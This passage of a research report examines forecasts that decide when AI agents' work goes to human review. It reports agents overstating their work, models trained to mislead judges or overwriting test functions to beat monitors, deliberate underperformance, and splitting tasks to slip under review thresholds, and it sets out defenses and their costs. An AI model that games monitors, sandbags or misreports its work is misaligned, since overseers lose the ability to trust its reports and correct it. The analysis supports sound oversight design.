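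However, Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows that more checking can reduce safety but not when this would happen with real people. The result also depends on giving one person an unlimited number of checks. A company that adds reviewers or schedules breaks could send more actions for review without the same loss of safety.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any visible failure. A falling rejection rate might mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. The share they catch estimates k in the cost rule. If that share falls from 80% to 40% over an afternoon, the threshold in the $500 example doubles from 5%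 to 10%, and the operator should send fewer runs to that reviewer or switch to a rested one.

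## How might an agent game the forecast?

The calculations so far assume that an agent's behavior is fixed. But if a high forecast lets an agent finish without interruption, or earns it a reward in training, the agent may start to act in ways that raise the forecast without making safe completion more likely. This is gaming, and it doesn't require intent. A model that learned to write confident reports because they earned more reward will mislead a forecaster that reads them, even if the model doesn't know the forecaster exists.

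Researchers have observed some kinds of gaming and only argued for others.

| Kind of gaming | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plans or reports that look better than the work | Overstated reports are common in current agents, but there is no proof that they aim at a forecast |
| Training that pushes a model toward whatever a judge or monitor rewards | Experiments, mostly with small models |
| Performing below ability so that unwanted work goes elsewhere | Models have underperformed on purpose in some tests of ability, but apparently not to lower a forecast |
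| Choosing or splitting tasks so that each looks safe | Argument only |

### The theory of strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change how they look to the decision maker. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could fill the attic with unread books. In the model, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player knows the rule and can alter the information it uses, but only does so if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of making the change.

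A trigger threshold creates the same incentive. Suppose a monitor gives each run an apparent safety score x, and runs that score below a threshold T go to a reviewer. Escaping review is worth b to the agent, and each point of apparent safety costs c to fake. The agent will fake the missing points if

c(T − x) < b, which means x > T − b/c.

If b is 10 and c is 1, every agent up to 10 points below the threshold will fake a passing score. Suppose runs with an honest score of 80 or more are safe enough to skip review. The operator can set the threshold at 80, or raise it to 90 to allow for faking.

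| Honest score | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | Goes to review | Goes to review |
| 70 to 80 | Escapes by faking | Goes to review |
| 80 to 90 | Escapes honestly | Escapes only by faking |
| Over 90 | Escapes honestly | Escapes honestly |

The higher threshold sends the right runs to review if the safe agents between 80 and 90 also fake. A safe agent at 85 that doesn't fake gets an unnecessary review. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any threshold more accurate than the ordinary one also makes acceptance harder for people who deserve it. They suggest that institutions should often choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. With software agents, most of the burden falls on the operator, who pays for the unnecessary reviews and for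 the tokens that agents use to look safe.

The values of b and c are hard to determine for a language model. In training, b could be the extra reward for a good rating. When the forecaster reads text that the agent wrote, c may be almost zero, because a reassuring sentence takes only a few tokens. The range b/c is then wide enough to include every agent, however unsafe. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers this case, in which c is zero and people can report anything. It proves that without audits, only rules that ignore self-reported information give nobody a reason to lie.

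### Reports that overstate the work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The benchmark for success was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

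The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. For example, if a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described mechanisms that did little as if they were important, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

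Owen and Bye don't think the write-ups were directly false, and they can't tell how much of the behavior was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a forecaster that read only the write-ups would have been too optimistic.

This was one task and two models, but a larger study found similar behavior on much simpler work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 12 models. Each agent reviewed a collection of documents or code small enough to fit in the model's context window all at once. No prompt encouraged the agents to lie. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

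Agents left at least one file unreviewed in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in about 20% it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

Models misled the reader in different ways. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 36 times but never left a gap unmentioned, while Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims but left 54 gaps unmentioned. A forecaster that looked only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

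Overstatement is common in ordinary use too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent told the user that its fix would create some missing database tables, but the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The user found out when the same errors came back.

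There is some evidence in the other direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cautions that the evidence against research agents comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single language model acting as judge. This objection applies less to Smyth and colleagues' coverage figures, which come directly from the record of what each agent opened.

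These agents' reports show that a forecaster can't safely treat an agent's report as a neutral description. None of the agents had a forecast to influence, so this isn't evidence of an agent trying to escape review.

### Training toward whatever the forecaster rewards

If outputs that fool a judge earn more reward, training makes them more common, so a model can behave as the theory predicts without working out b/c.

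*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to mislead human judges. People in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a small model during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Programming students then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after its training than before, although the share of correct programs hardly changed, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the students thought of, and its code had become harder to read.

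The model had 7 billion parameters and is now old, and the students had little time. But the reward was only meant to imitate how people check code, and nobody had trained the model to deceive.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, giving it 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The monitor was either a larger language model or a probe of Qwen's activations, and Qwen lost points when the monitor flagged its answer as cheating. They ran each setup ten times, and in most runs the model still learned to cheat.

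For comparison, they simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. With a 90% accurate monitor and a 3-point penalty, a cheating answer earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points,

while an honest attempt, with a 35% chance of passing, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

Honesty pays better here, but by the same arithmetic, cheating becomes more profitable once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%.

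Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had started out at least as accurate, because the simulated monitors' mistakes were random and had no pattern to learn. With the language model as judge, the share of cheating answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains why the judge failed.

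In three training runs that Wong and colleagues examined more closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, even though the model had never trained against them. So if an operator brings in a new forecaster after training, the model may already be able to fool it.

Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would stay accurate. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of problems when GLM 5.1 had been the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B had been. This difference can't be seen in a forecaster's score on old logs, because the agents in those logs had not adapted to that forecaster.

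Making honest work easier also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every training run on hard problems and in 60% of runs on easier ones. This fits the theory, since an agent has less to gain from faking when it can succeed honestly.

These experiments used one small model that wrote single answers, so the rates may be very different for a frontier agent on a long task. But the incentive would be the same if a developer rewarded agents for high forecasts. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to simulate an agent's environment began adding assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a judge rose, but its predictions were no more accurate.

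### Underperforming, and choosing or splitting tasks

An agent that wanted to avoid certain work could also gain from a low forecast. Suppose a company gives any task with a forecast below 50% to a person, and an agent succeeds at 60% of its database tasks. If the agent deliberately failed a quarter of the tasks it could do, its success rate would fall to 45%. An assessor trained on that record couldn't tell deliberate failure from inability, so its forecasts would fall below 50% and the company would start giving database tasks to a person.

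To game the forecast this way, an agent would need to care about which tasks come later and accept worse results now to avoid them. An agent that starts each run afresh and is rewarded only for the current task has little reason to do so. Agents that keep a memory between runs or train on long sequences of tasks may have more reason.

An agent could avoid review by splitting its work into smaller changes. Suppose a rule sends any code change with more than a 5% risk of failure to a reviewer. A change with an 18% risk would be reviewed. If the agent divides the same work into ten changes that each have an independent 2% risk, none would be, although the chance that at least one fails is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Programmers often split work for good reasons, such as making it easier to read, so an operator can't treat splitting as a sign of gaming. Applying the threshold to the combined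 risk of related changes would remove the advantage, but someone has to decide which changes belong together.

An agent that can pick its own tasks could build up a good record by choosing easy ones. This would distort any forecast based on the agent's overall success rate, though not necessarily one that accounts for difficulty.

### Defenses and their costs

A forecast made before the agent starts work can't be swayed by a plausible patch, as reviewers were in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, but it can't identify a bad attempt either. One compromise is to forecast both before and after the run and use the lower estimate, so that a persuasive patch can't raise the estimate above the first. Kaddour and colleagues found that, compared with using only the later forecast, this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5.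 The improvement probably came at least partly from lowering forecasts that were generally too high. The defense also fails if an agent wrote the task description.

**Withholding the agent's explanations** follows from the proof by Estornell and colleagues about free and unaudited claims, but it also discards honest warnings. In the file-review study, agents admitted to incomplete work in 152 runs. Hiding explanations may also confuse some judges. When GLM 5.1 reasoned before giving a verdict, it was inaccurate on answers that had no explanation outside the code, but it did better on them without reasoning.

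A less drastic option is to let the forecaster read the report and check it against the record of commands and results. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The detector needs complete records, and nobody has tested it on agents trained against it.

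Tests that the agent can't edit are probably the most dependable defense where good tests exist. They would have prevented the model in the experiment by Wong and colleagues from cheating by overwriting the test function. But someone has to write the tests, and the students' experience shows that a wrong program can pass tests that are too simple. Many tasks, such as writing a strategy document, have no adequate test.

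**Random audits.** An operator can check some of the runs that look safe enough to skip review. Estornell and colleagues proved that when a threshold decides who benefits, the best way to discourage lying is to audit everyone who could have gained from it with equal probability. If auditors concentrate on certain reports, lies of other kinds become more attractive. Suppose that a successful lie is worth b, and that an audit always exposes a lie, cancels the benefit and adds a penalty f. Lying stops paying once the chance of an audit reaches

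b / (b + f).

If gaming the forecast brings the agent a benefit of 10 and getting caught carries a penalty of 90, auditing 10% of runs is enough to deter it. The operator would have to audit every run if there were no penalty.

Fewer audits are needed if faking is itself costly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught lying loses a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than the cost of the credential. At 40%, the expected cost of lying rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20%.

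Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that overall welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to stop faking, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. They also find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare audits with severe penalties, although frequent audits with mild penalties are better for overall welfare.

It is less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. An operator can withdraw an agent's permissions, but this won't deter an agent that carries nothing over between runs. Audits still catch some bad work in that case. At the earlier price of $20 a check, auditing 10% of 1,000 safe-looking runs would cost $2,000. A developer could instead subtract reward during training when an audit finds a false report, but the model may then learn to fool the auditor too.

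Keeping the forecast secret makes it harder to game, because an agent can't aim at a threshold it doesn't know. However, Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. An agent that sees which of its actions trigger a review is well placed to infer the rule.

If developers keep the forecast from affecting the reward, training can't directly teach the model to raise it. But they also give up a training tool that sometimes works. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model learned to invent facts when writing biographies. A simple penalty from a judge had no effect, but combining a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier tasks fully suppressed the behavior.

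Removing flagged answers from the training data, instead of penalizing them, puts less pressure on the model. With probes, this prevented the model from changing its internal activations to avoid detection, though it still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With language models as judges, removing flagged answers didn't help. Very strong penalties could also hurt accuracy. In one setup with a doubled penalty, 40% of training runs ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers.

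An operator who rents a model usually can't find out which judges its developer used in training, and fooling one judge can carry over to others. Operators can also create similar pressure without training, by trying many prompts or agents and keeping whichever gets the highest forecasts. This tends to select those that look safest to the forecaster, so operators should choose using test results or audits instead.

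## Does a forecast stay accurate once people act on it?

Acting on a forecast changes the outcomes that would show whether it was right, even if no agent tries to game it. Acting on it can also change the forecaster's incentives.

### Missing outcomes

A run's chance of success depends on whether the operator intervenes, but the operator sees the outcome of only one choice. If an engineer takes over and fixes a bug, nobody learns whether the agent would have fixed it alone. If a monitor halts the run, there is no result.

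Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail. Courts want to predict which defendants would fail to appear if released, but they can observe this only for those a judge released. The others were probably riskier, so a model that does well on the released defendants may do badly on the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it has also become a problem for evaluating AI, because the available data come from the decisions the AI is supposed to improve.

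*StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that would create this problem in live use. It computes a failure score from an agent's last three actions and their results, and halts the run if the score crosses a threshold. The researchers trained it on completed runs, whose outcomes they knew. Once an operator uses such a monitor, the runs it halts have no outcome and can't become new training examples. The remaining runs never crossed the threshold, so the operator can't use them to find false alarms.

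Suppose a monitor halts 200 of 1,000 runs, and 40 of the other 800 fail. From these results alone, the agent's failure rate without the monitor could be anywhere from 4%, if all the halted runs would have succeeded, to 24%, if they would all have failed.

Some judges release more defendants than others, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this difference in a method called contraction. If a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict judge releases 70% of a similar group, an evaluator starts with the people the lenient judge released and removes those the model rates riskiest until 70% of that judge's original defendants are left. The evaluator then compares how many of them missed court with how many of the people released by the strict judge did. This avoids guessing what any jailed defendant would have done, but it doesn't work for an automatic threshold, which treats all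 flagged runs alike.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for an exact answer. The recorded information has to account for which cases were selected, and every kind of case needs some chance of being observed. An automatic trigger meets the first condition because the forecast is on record, but it fails the second because someone always intervenes in a flagged run.

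*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proves that counting every halted run as a failure changes what the forecaster is predicting. The best forecast becomes the probability that a run will be allowed to finish and will succeed. For example, if an agent has a 40% chance of success on a type of task and the monitor halts half of those runs regardless of their prospects, the recorded success rate will be 20%. A forecaster retrained on that record will learn to predict 20%, and the monitor may then halt even more runs.

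Raghu and colleagues instead propose scoring a forecast for a halted run as a weighted average of the score it would get if the run had succeeded and the score it would get if the run had failed. The weight on the success score is the run's chance of success when it stopped, which researchers can estimate by continuing the run many times from that point. Their proof covers runs that end because of a fixed limit on steps or computing, but not runs that a monitor halts because they look likely to fail.

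Researchers can observe outcomes that an intervention would otherwise hide if they use tasks they can repeat. In *Continue or Restart?*, Vasudev and colleagues replayed restarts of coding agents and compared them with letting the agents continue. In 216 of 224 combinations of token budget and threshold, continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting, whether the runs to restart were chosen by a predictor or at random. An operator who restarted live runs could not observe this directly.

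### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If they react as the researchers assume, any of the forecasts 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be exactly right.

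Forecasts that trigger oversight usually work the other way, since a warning brings help and makes failure less likely. This causes trouble when someone retrains the forecaster on runs that have already been corrected. Suppose an agent working alone fails half of its database tasks, and an engineer steps in whenever the forecast chance of failure is above 20%. The engineer rescues 80% of the would-be failures and spoils 5% of the would-be successes. The failure rate is then

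0.5 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5%.

If the operator retrains the forecaster every month on the previous month's results, this happens:

| Month | Forecast chance of failure | Does the engineer step in? | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | No | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 12.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | No | 50% |

Every forecast after the first fits the latest data perfectly and is wrong about the month ahead, although the agent never changes. No other fixed forecast would be right, because any forecast above 20% leads to a failure rate of 12.5% and any forecast below 20% leads to a rate of 50%.

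In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, however they influence events, but are often undesirable. The database example suggests how both can be true if accuracy means being right on average. A forecaster could give slightly over 20% for four fifths of the tasks, chosen at random, and slightly under 20% for the rest. The overall failure rate would then match the forecast, at 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%. But the engineer would miss a fifth of the tasks, each with a 50% chance of failing. A constant forecast of 50% would be much less accurate but would lead to fewer failures.

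The 50% forecast is correct about what happens if nobody intervenes. An operator can therefore avoid the monthly swings by training the forecaster only on runs that nobody corrected. But if the engineer steps in on every database task, there will be no new uncorrected database runs to train on.

Performative effects also make it hard to judge a forecaster by its accuracy in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a prediction model can stay accurate after deployment while causing harm, and that getting worse at telling cases apart may be a sign that the model is helping. Suppose a forecaster flags 200 of 400 runs, and that without intervention half of the flagged runs and a tenth of the others would fail. The engineer has the same effect as before.

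| Response to the flagged runs | Recorded failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 0.74 |
| The engineer steps in | 45 | 0.53 |
| Halt them and record them as failures | 220 | 0.95 |

The forecasts are identical in all three cases, but the forecaster looks almost useless when acting on its forecasts prevents the most failures, and excellent when acting on them prevents 100 successes. An operator who chose between forecasters by their AUROC in live use could easily pick the wrong one.

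### The forecaster's incentives

The Brier score rewards honesty when the forecast can't affect the result. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule of this kind generally stops rewarding honesty when the forecast is performative, meaning that it can affect the result.

Suppose a lower forecast of success brings an agent more help, and a forecast of p leads to a true success rate of 1 − 0.5p. The accurate forecast is 66.7%, because it leads to a success rate of 66.7%. But a forecaster scored by 1 minus the squared error gets a slightly higher expected score by reporting 62.5%. The lower forecast attracts more help and raises the true rate to 68.75%, about 6 points above the forecast, which makes the result a little easier to predict. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common. They showed that for forecasts with only two outcomes,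 scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

The incentive to misreport can be much stronger when a forecast decides which agent gets a task. Suppose a forecaster believes that agent A has a 60% chance of success and agent B has 10%. The operator gives the task to the agent with the higher forecast and pays the forecaster 1 − (outcome − forecast)², based only on the agent that did the work. Honest forecasts get A chosen and earn an average of

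1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76.

If the forecaster reports 5% for A and 10% for B, B gets the task and the average pay rises to

1 − (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.91.

The forecaster earns more because B's failure is easier to predict, while the operator's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%. Nobody gives the task to A, so nobody discovers that the forecast was false.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) analyze this problem in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. Robin Hanson had proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the operator uses the final forecasts to pick one. Bets on the other actions are void. Othman and Sandholm then showed that such a rule can't guarantee honesty if the forecasts fully determine the choice. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a company is choosing between solar and wind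 energy, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader believes that solar's chance is only a third. Correcting only that forecast earns the trader nothing, because the company then picks wind and the bet on solar is void. The trader does better by also claiming that wind is hopeless, so that the company picks solar and the correction earns money.

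Chen and colleagues prove that every action in a decision market needs some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The operator also has to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any.

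In the example with agents A and B, the operator could give the task to the agent with the lower forecast 10% of the time. The table shows the forecaster's average pay.

| Rule | Honest forecasts | A reported at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the higher forecast | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 10% random choice, ordinary pay | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 10% random choice, score divided by probability | 1.67 | 1.37 |

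Besides choosing at random, the operator has to divide the forecaster's score by the probability with which the chosen agent was picked. On average, the forecaster then earns the sum of its expected scores for the two agents, whichever one is more likely to get the task. A false forecast for A therefore only lowers the forecaster's score for A.

The random choices reduce the operator's success rate from 60% to 55%. Using them only 1% of the time would lower it by half a percentage point, but the score for a rare choice would then be multiplied by 100 instead of 10, so the forecaster's pay would depend heavily on luck. If a developer used such scores as the reward for training a language model, the added noise would also slow its learning.

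An operator can avoid the randomness by asking a single expert only which agent to use and paying a bonus if that agent succeeds. Recommending A is then the expert's best choice. Chen and colleagues show that this approach works for many kinds of preferences, but it doesn't produce the probability that a trigger threshold needs. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes another way. If several forecasters report at the same time without seeing each other's answers, none of them can be sure which action their report will lead to. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty can replace random choice.

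A forecaster that learns only from past outcomes has less opportunity to gain by steering decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several such methods, including repeated retraining, produce accurate or nearly accurate forecasts once the process settles. But the process may never settle, as the database example shows.

### When the agent changes

Forecasts can also go wrong when the operator switches to a new agent. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested whether a predictor's confidence stays calibrated for an agent it wasn't trained on. The predictor followed Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval design and predicted success or failure as soon as it was at least 95% confident. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, training on nine agents and testing on the tenth.

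The predictor gave an early verdict on 2,822 runs. On average, its confidence was 2 points too high when it predicted success and 11 points too high when it predicted failure. Correcting for each agent's base rate reduced the error for failure to 4 points, but the correction used the new agent's actual results, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. Cao also trained predictors on eight agents and applied each one to the remaining two. After the same correction, the two new agents' calibration errors typically differed by 2 points for success and 4 for failure, too little to meet the standard Cao had set for a widespread problem.

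Two errors were larger, however, and persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the confidence threshold. After the base-rate correction, predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 percentage points too confident, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident. Before the correction, the predictor's confidence averaged 97% when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. An operator who skipped checks on these runs would expect 3 failures per 100 runs but get 22. At the earlier costs of $20 for a check and $500 for a failure, these runs would be well worth checking, but an operator who relied on the forecast would not check them.

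Cao couldn't establish that either error extends to a second benchmark, TerminalBench. There, the predictor never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. It predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6 only 45 times and was overconfident by 6 points, with an interval from 11 points underconfident to 26 points overconfident. Among 29 models on that benchmark, Cao found one clear large error, in which the predictor was underconfident. The predictor may therefore make only small errors on most new agents, but a good average doesn't show which agents will be exceptions. Cao recommends checking the predictor on each new agent before relying on it to stop runs.

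An agent can also change without its operator doing anything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a model provider's update can alter a product's behavior even though the product's own code stays the same. It also cites research on clinical prediction models, whose performance can decline considerably if nobody regularly recalibrates or revalidates them.

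### Random holdouts and recalibration

An operator can recover some of the missing outcomes by leaving a random share of flagged runs alone. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 200 of 1,000 runs, and 40 of the other 800 failed. Suppose the operator lets a random 10% of the flagged runs continue, and 9 of these 20 fail. Each one stands for ten flagged runs, so the estimated number of failures without the monitor is

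40 + 9/0.1 = 130,

or 13% of all runs. This replaces the range of 4% to 24% with an estimate, though still a rough one. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate among flagged runs could be anywhere from 23% to 68%. After 200 such runs, the margin would be about 7 points either way.

These holdouts also give the forecaster new examples of uncorrected runs. If the operator gives each of them ten times the weight in training and scoring, the forecaster can't improve its expected score by changing which runs get flagged.

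Holdouts cost little when the usual response is to halt the run, because the main cost is the tokens to finish it. They cost more when they replace a useful check. If a flagged run has a 45% chance of a $500 failure, and a $20 check would catch 80% of failures, skipping the check has an average net cost of $160. The operator can avoid most of this loss by letting the agent finish in an isolated copy of its environment, recording the result, and then having a person check it before anyone uses it. This doesn't work for actions with immediate effects outside the copy, such as sending a payment. Holdouts are reasonable only where someone can undo the harm, so forecasts of irreversible harm will remain harder to test.

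The same approach can test checks within a run. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call a random one-in-two chance of being reviewed before the agent carried it out. Because they knew this probability, they could estimate the effect of reviewing different kinds of call without replaying any runs. In a simulated online shop, they estimated that reviews improved the success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second set of tasks, the effect varied between agents and between the abilities being tested. The operator of a live agent would probably want to skip far fewer than half of the reviews. The researchers also warn that the effects of single reviews don't simply add up, because each review can change what the agent does next.

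The operator should recalibrate the forecasts on a regular schedule and after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set. It also suggests measuring how often the old and new versions make a different type of decision, such as answering instead of asking for help. If they do so on 30 of 200 requests, someone should inspect those 30, though the change may be an improvement. The measure misses cases where the type of decision stays the same but the answer gets worse, so the operator still has to score the results.

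*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. Whenever the model version changes, the agent is suspended until its monitor has a new baseline and the agent has passed validation again. This is burdensome when models change every few months, so it makes most sense for agents that can do serious harm. For other agents, a small test can catch the largest forecasting errors. If a forecaster claims 97% confidence in an agent's success and the true rate is 78%, 50 completed runs should contain about 11 failures instead of the one or two implied by the forecast.

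## What happened when Meta let risk forecasts decide which code people review?

Meta has used forecasts of harm to decide how closely people check its code since at least 2023. Its Diff Risk Score estimates the chance that a proposed change (a "diff") will cause a production incident, meaning a fault serious enough to affect users. The score comes from a model separate from the change's author. Unlike most forecasts of an agent's success, it is calculated after the work is done and covers only harm, so a useless change can still be rated low-risk. In the early years, most of the scored code was written by people rather than agents.

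### How the score works

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the score. The first is a logistic regression on about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touches, how often its author has changed the code before, and whether an earlier change to the same file caused an incident. The second is a 13-billion-parameter language model that Meta had trained on its own past code changes. Its input is the new change's title, test plan and code.

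The researchers added a "1" to the end of each past change that had caused an incident and a "0" to the others, then trained the language model to predict that last token. The risk score for a new change is the probability the model gives to "1". Google's bug-repair forecaster works in much the same way but uses the word "success" instead of a digit. Abreu and colleagues decided against asking the model to write out a risk score as a number because they expected its answers to be inconsistent from one change to the next.

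The score isn't the probability of an incident. Incidents are so rare that the researchers trained the model on a sample with only five harmless changes for every harmful one, while the test data had about 594 harmless changes for every harmful one. If the model learned the training proportions exactly, a score of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 0.8%.

Meta therefore sets its thresholds by rank, as Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*. To hold back 20% of new changes, for example, engineers run the model on three to six months of past changes and use the score that the riskiest 20% exceeded as the threshold. The model needs to rank changes well, but its scores don't need to be calibrated, and managers can decide in advance how much work to hold up. But a percentile threshold doesn't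 limit the risk itself. If every change became twice as risky and Meta recalculated the threshold, the rule would still hold back only 20%.

### Code freezes

Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, periods when engineers can't add changes to the main codebase. It freezes code during busy times such as Black Friday, and on weekends, when few engineers are around to fix an incident. Originally, a freeze blocked all changes. Meta then asked experts to list the riskiest parts of the codebase and froze only those. In a test on past data, the experts' list would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A regression that scored each change would have caught 60.8% of incidents while holding back the same share of changes.

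Meta could also use the score to vary how strict it was. It held back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, 10% at intermediate times and 50% at the most sensitive times. Abreu and colleagues tested both versions of the score at these levels on 181,052 changes and 305 incidents from one part of the company in 2023.

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model | Changes held back per incident caught (language model) |
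|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same share of incidents, so both forecasters rank changes far better than chance. But more than 99% of the changes they hold back are harmless. Without the training on past incidents, a classifier that used the same language model's internal representation of each change caught only 12.1% of incidents at the 5% level, fewer than the simple regression.

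"Caught" means only that the harmful change was held back. Its author can make it safer, wait for the freeze to end, or give a reason to land it anyway. Mockus and colleagues note that a weekend freeze is mainly meant to delay incidents until weekdays, when more people can deal with them.

The largest early use was during the 2023 winter holidays. Meta held back 16% of changes, and authors landed about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes landed, but incidents fell by 52%.

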